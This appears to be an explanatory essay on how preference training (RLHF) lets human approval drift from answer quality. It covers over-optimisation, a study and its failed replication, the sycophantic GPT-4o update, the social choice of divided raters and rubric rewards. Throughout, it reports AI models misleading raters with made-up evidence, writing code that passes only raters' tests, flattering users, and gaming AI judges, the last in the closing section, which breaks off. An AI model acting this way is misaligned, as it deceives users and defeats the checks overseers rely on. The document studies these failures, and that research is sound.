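Developers rely on the penalty for drifting from the starting model to prevent this. In these experiments, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training early and did not produce a better gold score for a given amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimisation in methods that leave out the reward model and train the assistant directly on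 comparisons, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results too.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence developers allow. Developers should therefore let the assistant drift further only in proportion to log M. When the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

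All of these experiments used a gold model in place of human raters, so they measure how far the proxy departs from approval but can't show whether approval tracks quality. If the gold model overrates flattery, for example, a proxy that learns to overrate it too counts as a success.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment with human raters

Researchers need real raters and questions with known answers to measure the gap between approval and quality. Wen and colleagues used two tasks that allowed this, each with a model of about 7 billion parameters. In the reading task, the model saw a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

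The reading model was trained with one of two reward models. The task-specific one had learned from people's evaluations of such arguments, and the general one from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. There were too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model for them. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot study that raters usually wrote two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

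The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Raters had three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They could see the passage or run the program, but did not know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

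| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely changed. After training on the task-specific reward, the model's arguments led raters to the wrong verdict more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase of 24.1 points in the first row or 18.3 in the last. Raters also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on answers to the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the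 programs written after it.

The outputs suggest how the models misled people. The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but did so more convincingly after. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. Before RLHF, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which raters easily noticed. The programming model learned to write code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests that raters tried. One such program passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, while the version from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first one.

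A control experiment supports the claim that the reward was the cause. Wen and colleagues trained the same models on true correctness and had raters judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and raters accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the proxy. But approval rose only slightly or even fell. Training had not rewarded the reading model for explaining its answers, so its arguments were often unconvincing and raters often said they were unsure. Raters can therefore fail to recognize a right answer as well as approve a wrong one.

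Wen and colleagues also tested whether software could find what raters missed. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did barely better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* interprets this as a sign that the probe did not transfer to a new task, not as evidence that the model contains no detectable trace of its errors.

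There are several objections to the set-up. The models were small even for 2024, and nobody can carefully read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. Rewarding a program for passing two easy tests strongly encourages programs that pass only easy tests. Wen and colleagues defend this reward by noting that raters' verdicts correlated with it (0.59) almost as well as with each other (0.63), and better than with true correctness (0.49). They concede that they did not vary the skill of the raters, and that a more detailed question than "is it correct?" might have made raters harder to mislead.

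### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had set out to build on the study, and at first got the same result when they reran the reading experiment with the original code. Then they noticed that each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

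The cause was in the code, which cut each passage off so early, at a setting of 482 tokens, that the remaining text was insufficient to determine the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases, according to an assessment by GPT-4o. The reward model was given none of the passage. In those cases the model could not know the answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could only teach the model to sound convincing.

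Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model but cut the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passage.

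Their evidence is also incomplete, as they acknowledge. They had the computing budget to correct only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, their code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task.

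Wen and colleagues say in a reply in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they withheld the passage on purpose to simulate raters who have no time to check long sources. They add that many companies without the computing power of the largest laboratories also have to truncate text. This is a reasonable experiment, but the 2024 paper doesn't describe it. The paper presents the set-up as "standard, innocuous practices", and a reader would not guess that the reward model was never given the passage.

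The reading figures therefore show what can happen when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of ordinary RLHF. That condition is plausible for open-ended questions, since a rater who knows nothing about the mother's tablets is in much the same position as a reward model without the passage. But the replication is also the best evidence that preference training can improve accuracy. The general reward model had learned from ordinary users' votes, and when it was given the facts, training on its scores made the answers more accurate.

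Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in real products, though with feedback from users rather than hired raters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involves sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

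OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added another, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that several changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says the clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

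The checks before the launch did not stop it. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the positive results and the testers' unease, and its decision to launch was one it later called "the wrong call".

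By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognized the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

The account comes from OpenAI, the company that made the mistake, which calls it an early assessment. OpenAI has not shown what the update would have been like without the thumbs signal, so the clicks probably contributed but are not a proven cause. The episode does show that A/B tests are a poor check on a model trained to please users, because both the clicks and the tests measured whether users liked the replies. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that when approval is used for both training and evaluation, the failures of the two will be correlated. The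 same concern applies to public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a click, but it still measures how the user feels about the advice.

### Why agreement earns reward

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) specify when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. They consider messages in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Light training makes agreement more common exactly when the starting model's agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than its correcting ones. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify.

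Under stronger training, the average reward no longer determines whether agreement becomes more common, because the optimum gives exponentially more weight to higher rewards. Suppose every correcting reply has a reward of 0, and agreeing replies have a reward of −1, except for one in a hundred that is unusually charming and gets 5. Corrections then have a clearly higher average reward. With a strong penalty for drifting (β = 10 in the RLHF formula), training lowers the odds of agreement by about 9%. With a weaker penalty (β = 1), it raises them by about 85%, because the charming replies now dominate. The same reward is a good guide under light training and a bad one under heavy training, which the simple model of quality plus appeal could not reproduce.

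The bias towards agreement starts with the raters. When a reward model fits their choices exactly, the average difference in reward between an agreeing reply and a correcting one equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply. A few pairs in which nearly all raters reject the agreeing reply can therefore outweigh many in which a small majority choose it. If 60% of raters choose the agreeing reply in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, the average slightly favours correction.

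Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each message they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40% of the messages. As N grew, choosing the best of N replies made sycophancy more common on those messages and less common on the rest. A developer who looks only at the overall average could therefore miss that selecting for approval reduces honesty on a large minority of these questions.

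These were factual questions on which the researchers already knew the user was wrong. Their proposed remedy depends on the same knowledge. It subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief, and the penalty is just large enough to keep agreement at the starting model's level. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test it themselves. The remedy also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which the assistant might learn to evade by endorsing beliefs more subtly. It can't be applied to the daughter's belief that she ought to give up her job, because nobody can say whether that belief is false.

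*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because the fault is in the structure of the signal. Raters have to reduce a complicated judgement to a choice between two replies, and agreement with the user remains an easy cue. The paper is right that more data would not remove the bias. Shapira and colleagues' analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, and the bias persists because the reward model reproduces it accurately. But calling the fault structural seems too strong, since the bias depends on who is rating and what they know. Reward models preferred the correction on most of the messages in the experiment.

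Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies, because they may share the misconception. This would help explain why thumbs-up clicks from users caused problems that ratings from independent workers might not have.

The evidence for the bias itself is firmer. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues that found people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. They also cite evidence from 2025 that sycophancy can persist in frontier systems.

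### What better raters and mixed signals can contain

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable and fundamental ones. Developers could solve or greatly reduce the tractable problems by improving RLHF. Addressing the fundamental ones would require a method other than RLHF, or other safety measures to compensate for them.

Their tractable problems include unrepresentative raters, careless mistakes and raters who can't see everything relevant, as with the robotic hand. Their fundamental problems include tasks too difficult for people to judge, raters whom a model can mislead, the reward hacking that any imperfect proxy tends to lead to, and the limits of comparisons. As an example of those limits, suppose raters always see that option A is worth 1. In 40% of cases they recognise that option B is worth 10, but in the rest they overlook its value and rate it 0. Most comparisons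 then favour A, although B's average rating is four times as high.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp, and sycophancy is an example. They list it as tractable when it comes from raters' biases, but also mention it among the ways models mislead people. Both descriptions seem right. A rater who knows the subject and has no stake in the answer can correct much of the bias on factual questions, but a skilful enough reply can mislead any rater.

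Defenders of preference training can accept most of this and reply that developers don't have to rely on approval alone. They can hire better raters, give them more time and evidence, and combine their judgements with other signals. The evidence supports this reply. Wen and colleagues' models misled people far less when trained on true correctness. Chandna and colleagues got more accurate answers from a preference-based reward by including the passage in its input. According to OpenAI, another reward signal had kept GPT-4o's sycophancy under control until the update weakened that signal.

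Most of these successes, however, depended on facts that someone could check. If a developer adds a pharmacist's verdict on the tablets to the training signals, the assistant will probably stop giving dangerous advice about them. The additional signals on whether the daughter should give up her job are mostly more opinions. They help if their errors differ from hers, for instance because an experienced social worker is less easily swayed by praise for her devotion. Written criteria may also help, although assistants can learn to exploit them.

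Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of layering, which they call defence in depth, but warn that safeguards whose failures are unrelated may be hard to find. OpenAI had such a safeguard in its testers, who noticed something that the clicks and A/B tests missed. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches based on qualitative warnings, even when the A/B tests look good.

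## The case that people disagree about what a good answer is

The argument that approval drifts away from quality depends on there being a single standard of quality. That is a reasonable assumption for a Python program or a claim about a tablet. But two experienced social workers could study the daughter's situation for a month and disagree about whether she should move in with her mother, without either having made a mistake. They may weigh the mother's safety against the daughter's income differently, or one may have watched more carers run out of money.

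Several proponents of this view work on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. They claim that some disagreements between raters, though not all, reflect different values or circumstances, and that a single reward score describes a divided group badly.

### What the vote leaves out

A 75 to 25 vote for reply A over reply B gives a reward gap of about 1.10, regardless of why the raters split. Different groups of raters can produce the same vote. If each rater has a private reward gap between the two replies and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, all three groups below choose A about 75% of the time.

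| Group | Private gaps (A minus B) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A | +1.10 for all | +1.10 |
| Firm split | +6 for 75 raters, −6 for 25 | +3.0 |
| Firm split, with a more strongly opposed minority | +6 for 75 raters, −24 for 25 | −1.5 |

In the last group, B has the higher average value, but the reward model still scores A higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that vote shares can't reliably identify the reply with the higher average value unless the probability of choosing a reply rises in a straight line with its value advantage over the other reply. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that probability rises in an S-shaped curve.

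The worrying case for safety is when a minority seriously objects to the reply that most raters prefer. Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to the daughter. Reply X tells her that a loving daughter would move in and that the money will sort itself out. Reply Y sets out what she would gain and lose either way. Sixty raters have secure incomes and find X slightly more encouraging, so they value X at 0.6 and Y at 0.5. The other forty have cared for a parent or have no savings. They think X would do harm and value it at −1.0, but they also value Y at 0.5.

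X wins the vote by 60 to 40. Its average value is (60 × 0.6 − 40 × 1.0) / 100 = −0.04, while Y's is 0.5. The reward model still scores X higher than Y by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With a weak penalty for drifting (β = 0.1), an assistant that used to write X and Y equally often would write X about 98% of the time at the optimum. The votes would have been the same if the forty had valued X at 0.49, because a comparison records which of two replies a person prefers, not how bad the worse one is.

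*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar case, in which a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These wealthier customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. This makes things slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income. It proves that with hidden context, even unlimited comparisons may not be enough to rank replies by average value.

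They also prove that comparisons usually give the right order if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply's value. Much ordinary disagreement may be like this. The 60/40 example is different because people differ widely in how much they value X but all value Y equally.

The averages are open to objection because they treat one person's −1.0 as comparable with another's 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. And if developers collected scores instead of choices, raters could gain influence by exaggerating. But the example doesn't depend on extreme numbers, since X has the lower average whenever the forty value it at more than 0.15 below Y.

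With more than two replies, the outcome also depends on which replies the raters see. An unconstrained reward model ranks replies by their *Borda count*, which is the probability that a rater prefers the reply to another one drawn at random. Suppose the developers add a paraphrase of Y that everyone finds slightly worse than Y. X's Borda count is 0.6, since 60% of raters prefer it to either version. Y's is the average of 0.4 (against X) and 1 (against the paraphrase), or 0.7. Y now has the higher reward, although nobody has changed their mind. Language models produce many such near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others, but someone still has to decide how close is close enough.

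### Clinicians who disagree

Even experts disagree about what a good answer is, which suggests that disagreement doesn't come only from ignorance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, who wrote ideal replies, rated the model's replies or gave advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies in serious mental-health situations. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

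How good this level of agreement is depends on how often the clinicians would agree by chance. If they call half of all replies desirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the chance-corrected figure is between about 0.4 and 0.5. If they call 80% desirable, chance agreement rises to 68%, and the corrected figure falls to between 0.1 and 0.3. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" and doesn't say why the clinicians differed.

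In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked why raters disagree. Three psychiatrists practised rating together and discussed their differences for 90 minutes, then rated 360 replies from four language models on eight five-point scales. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, and values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on ADHD.

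The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply was clear about the limits of an AI. The strictest gave 92% of replies a 2, and explained in an interview that to get a high mark, a reply had to remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists have different but defensible clinical philosophies, which further discussion could not reconcile, and that averaging their scores would blur these differences.

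The interviews do suggest a real disagreement about what an AI owes its users. But one more sentence in the instructions could have made both psychiatrists apply the same standard, even if they still disagreed about whether it was the right one. The figures are also weaker evidence about RLHF than they seem, because a rater who is stricter about everything lowers this kind of reliability but may still pick the same reply in a comparison. The paper is also inconsistent about its two harm scales, since it first says that 5 is the best score on every scale, then treats high harm scores as a sign of more harm. The strictest psychiatrist averaged over 4.7 on both. If 5 is best, this psychiatrist thought the replies were nearly harmless, which doesn't fit the paper's account of a rater who found them dangerous and inadequate.

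### Linking ratings to raters

Differences between groups are hard to tell from differences between individuals when there are only three raters. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited 123 Americans, balanced as far as possible by age and ethnicity, who all judged the same 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. After the researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, each conversation had 104 judgements, compared with three to five in most projects. A second set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States.

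In the smaller set, raters judged conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time. In-house safety experts disagreed with the majority on 34% of the conversations, including 30% where they saw a danger and the majority saw none. The experts may have noticed harms that the public missed, or they may have applied company policy more strictly. Either way, a developer who kept only the majority's verdict would have lost the warnings of any raters who agreed with the experts.

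For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries about their backgrounds and values, then had them talk to 21 language models about subjects of their choice and rate the replies from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, many of them deliberately controversial. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven in Africa. Even people who asked near-identical questions, such as "Does God exist?", differed in which replies they preferred.

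Kirk and colleagues also estimate that in their US sample, even the most popular model would be participants' first choice among four only 45% of the time. They infer that no single model will satisfy everyone. This is probably true, but the figure is weak evidence for it, because even if everyone had identical tastes, the best model would not write the best reply to every message.

Raters also can't express a preference for a reply they aren't shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between replies that leaned towards different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Their choices varied widely. Twenty-one language models answering the same prompts in English leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's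 scores. When a model wrote four replies independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional reply. Asking it to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

Some of the spread among people is probably noise, because each person's score is an average over a small number of choices and people clustered around the balanced replies. But the result about the models matters for all preference data, because if all the replies on offer share an outlook, raters can appear to agree only because they had nothing to disagree about. The researchers used the more varied replies to build a new dataset of 233,319 comparisons, in which at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies.

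### What to do with a divided vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a range of values for each reply instead of one score. In the simpler version, each reply has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the model learns them from comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The model can detect a split because a contested reply has an unusual pattern of votes against other replies. Suppose everyone values a third reply, Z, at 0. Everyone then prefers Y to Z, yet X gets 60% of the vote against Y and 60% against Z. A large σ for X fits these results better than any single score, since a reply that beats Y should beat the weaker Z more easily.

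Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harm comparisons, without giving the model labels to distinguish the two. The replies explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harm data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. They also found that judging each reply by the low end of its predicted range made the reward model less likely to score harmful replies above safe ones.

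In the 60/40 example, judging by the low end would correctly favour Y. But it would also let a small group block any reply it strongly disliked, including accurate information about contraception or religion. Developers can use the method to find conflicts, but not to decide whose objection should count. Its estimated averages can also be wrong, because it still learns from comparisons alone.

Another proposal is to replace the Borda count with a different voting rule. Most people may prefer A to B, most may prefer B to C, and most may prefer C to A, and no single ranking can represent this. Instead of ranking replies, *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a mix of replies that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes, so the assistant may sometimes write A and sometimes B or C.

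Halpern and colleagues explain that, in one standard model of how people choose, this method gives the best possible worst-case guarantee on average value when each rater contributes a single comparison. It still would not help the forty, because Nash learning always chooses a reply that beats every other by a majority, and here that reply is X. Developers therefore need better information as well as a better rule. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the kinds of raters in a group, and developers could then choose a rule that protects people who stand to lose a lot.

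Personalisation avoids the vote by giving different users different replies. A financially secure daughter might get one answer and a daughter without savings another. This makes sense for tone, religion and much advice, but Zhang and colleagues found that four common methods were poor at steering a model towards particular values when the training replies were too similar. The methods worked much better with the deliberately varied replies. This shows that models can learn to favour a value, but it doesn't show that users would be better off. Kirk and colleagues point out that people may prefer things that are bad for them or for others. A personalised assistant could easily become better at flattering its user, and it could also affect people who have no say in its settings, such as the daughter's mother.

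The public could also help decide the rules. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that social choice theory should guide decisions about who gives input, what they are asked and how developers combine the answers, perhaps into a "representative constitution". PRISM gives some reason for optimism, since most participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, although they were divided on whether an assistant should reflect their own values. But what people said in the survey was only weakly related to how they later judged replies, so people who agree on the rules may still disagree about particular replies.

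### Whether preferences are the right target

All of these remedies try to satisfy preferences more fairly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a choice between two replies doesn't record those reasons. Some values may also have no common scale. The daughter may be unable to say whether her career matters more than her mother's wish to stay at home, but a rater who has to choose between replies will still pick one. Preferences also change with time and context, and a theory of how to satisfy them doesn't determine which ones are acceptable.

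They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, as a good assistant would, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. Raters would then judge whether a reply meets a particular standard rather than whether they like it. In the daughter's case, the standard might be that an adviser must state the main drawbacks of each option and must not use guilt to pressure her. All hundred raters could accept this standard, whatever they would do in her place, and X would fail it.

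This seems the right response to the 60/40 example, and it fits the finding that Sparrow's raters agreed more on specific rules than on harm in general. But negotiation may not produce agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed about one such standard, what an AI must disclose to someone in distress. Somebody has to choose between their views or combine them, which raises the problems of voting again. Tan and colleagues describe their arguments as relatively brief and not meant to be decisive.

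### Telling different values from mistakes

Sceptics reply that much of this disagreement comes from carelessness, vague instructions or missing facts. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) criticise Anthropic's decision to leave "helpful" and "harmless" undefined. They cite experiments in which people rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical, which is hard to defend as a difference of values. Missing context can divide even careful experts. One of the psychiatrists said about picturing the user behind a message, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

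The term "hidden context" covers both rater error and principled disagreement. A tired rater's mistake and a principled rater's objection can produce the same recorded preference, and a model that predicts a wide range of values for an answer doesn't show which one caused it. The difference matters because developers should average out mistakes but not well-founded objections.

One test is to ask the same people again after they have forgotten their first answers. In the group where everyone leans towards A with a probability of 75%, a rater gives the same answer twice only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. In the firmly split groups, nearly everyone repeats their choice. Two different raters agree about 62.5% of the time in all of these groups, so only repeating the question distinguishes them. This test can distinguish wavering from conviction, but people can be consistently wrong, as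 when a rater who believes that a dangerous tablet is safe says so both times.

Developers could detect that kind of error by giving a random half of the raters more time and the same evidence, such as a pharmacist's note about the mother's tablets. If those raters disagree less than the other half, missing knowledge explained at least part of the disagreement. Giving raters a fuller description of the user would similarly show how much they disagreed because they were imagining different people. I expect both changes would settle most disagreements about the tablets but few about whether the daughter should give up her job.

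Discussion can bring out facts and reasons that nobody had thought to mention, but Jafari and colleagues worry that it also produces conformity. Asking people again in private, some time after the discussion, would help show whether they were persuaded or just being polite. The researchers' own study can't show this, because each psychiatrist rated each reply only once and didn't discuss the final ratings with the others.

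A rater's background is a useful clue but not proof. If the forty who reject X are mostly former carers, they probably know something about the daughter's situation that the others don't. But members of a group can share a misconception. Rating times are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Aroyo and colleagues used very fast answers to identify careless raters, while Halpern and colleagues cite research that uses response times to estimate how strongly people prefer one reply. A quick answer may come from someone who didn't read the conversation or from someone who had no doubt. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere belief from error needs more work.

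## The case for writing success down as rules and rubrics

Even if developers could separate raters' mistakes from their values, they would still have to decide how the assistant should behave. Proponents of written standards want developers to put that decision in writing. They concede that nobody has a complete definition of a good answer, but argue that a developer can write and publish the best partial one available. An AI judge (a language model that scores replies in place of a rater) can then apply that definition, and the developer can revise it when the results are bad.

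A reward model also contains a standard, but nobody can read it. If it has learned to score a warm reply above a frank one, the daughter's brother can't point to the sentence he objects to. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue for this reason that explicit principles, which people can inspect and edit, should guide the reward instead.

### From one constitution to a rubric for every prompt

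Anthropic tried an early version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). It trained an assistant to be less harmful without any human labels for harm. People supplied a short list of principles, and a language model used them to judge replies. Anthropic wanted to make the principles behind the assistant's behaviour more transparent, and to be able to change the objective without collecting new ratings. It also wanted to get rid of the evasive replies that its earlier harm ratings had encouraged.

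Developers have since expanded such lists into constitutions and model specifications, detailed documents that combine general principles with specific rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes how these documents shape the training signal. According to the paper, OpenAI's Model Spec was the only detailed one open to the public as of October 2025.

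A rubric can list what a good reply to the daughter should contain, which a constitution can't do because it has to cover every conversation. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational testing, where a marker checks explicit criteria one at a time instead of giving an overall impression. By their account, AI researchers first used rubrics mainly to evaluate models, and began using them for training after verifiable rewards had worked well in mathematics and coding but provided no signal for open-ended tasks.

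*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics directly as training rewards. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, a language model read a reference answer, wrote 7 to 20 criteria, and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During training, GPT-4o-mini scored 16 of the assistant's replies to each prompt against the rubric, and the algorithm favoured replies that scored above the average for the 16.

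### The reward formula

The usual way to turn a judge's verdicts into one number is:

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of errors avoided) / total weight

The result lies between 0 and 1. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, such as "the final answer is 42".

Suppose a developer writes a rubric for the daughter's question. A reply should set out what she would gain and lose under each option (weight 5) and name services that could help her mother stay at home (weight 3). Telling her to stop her mother's tablets without asking a doctor is an error (weight 4). One long reply meets both requirements but also makes the error. A short reply sets out the gains and losses and avoids the error, but names no services.

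| Situation | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric, accurate judge | 8/12 = 0.67 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Developer left the error off the rubric | 8/8 = 1.00 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Error is on the rubric, but the judge overlooks it | 12/12 = 1.00 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

The short reply wins in the first row, and the dangerous one wins in the other two. In the second row, it wins because the rubric is incomplete, which a better judge can't fix. In the third row, the rubric is fine but the judge makes a mistake.

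The result also depends on the weights. The long reply gains 3 by naming services, so the short reply wins only if the error weighs more than 3. If the error weighed 2, the long reply would win by 0.80 to 0.70 even with a flawless judge. For some failures, developers can avoid this trade-off by requiring every reply to meet a criterion, as Jia and colleagues do with requirements that a program can check. For other failures, someone has to decide how much useful information makes up for one dangerous sentence.

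### What rubric training achieved

Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. To train the best model, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score, which worked better than adding up fixed weights. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so it is unclear how much of the gain a different judge would have confirmed. The science models provide a more independent check because they were tested on multiple-choice questions with known answers, where the gain was up to 7%.

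Rubrics written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of generic criteria such as "the response is concise". In a further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the model trained on overall ratings scored 23.9%. Training on rubrics written by a language model gave 32.0% when that model had no reference answer and 35.9% when it had one, slightly more than the 34.8% from human-written rubrics. No reference answer to the daughter's question would satisfy both her and her brother, so 32.0% is the more relevant figure for questions like hers. It is still much better than 23.9%, but these were medical prompts, and many medical criteria concern facts.

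### When the model learns to fool the judge

In May 2026 a team at Scale AI that included several of the method's inventors published a much less favorable assessment. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines whether rubric scores rise during training because the replies improve or because the model finds weaknesses in the scoring. The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical prompts and another on science prompts, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of three frontier models that played no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the replies against the same rubrics.

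Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%. Training can exploit a judge's mistakes just as it exploits a reward model's, even though a developer might reasonably consider either of these judges good enough.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart to find the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit. They then calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

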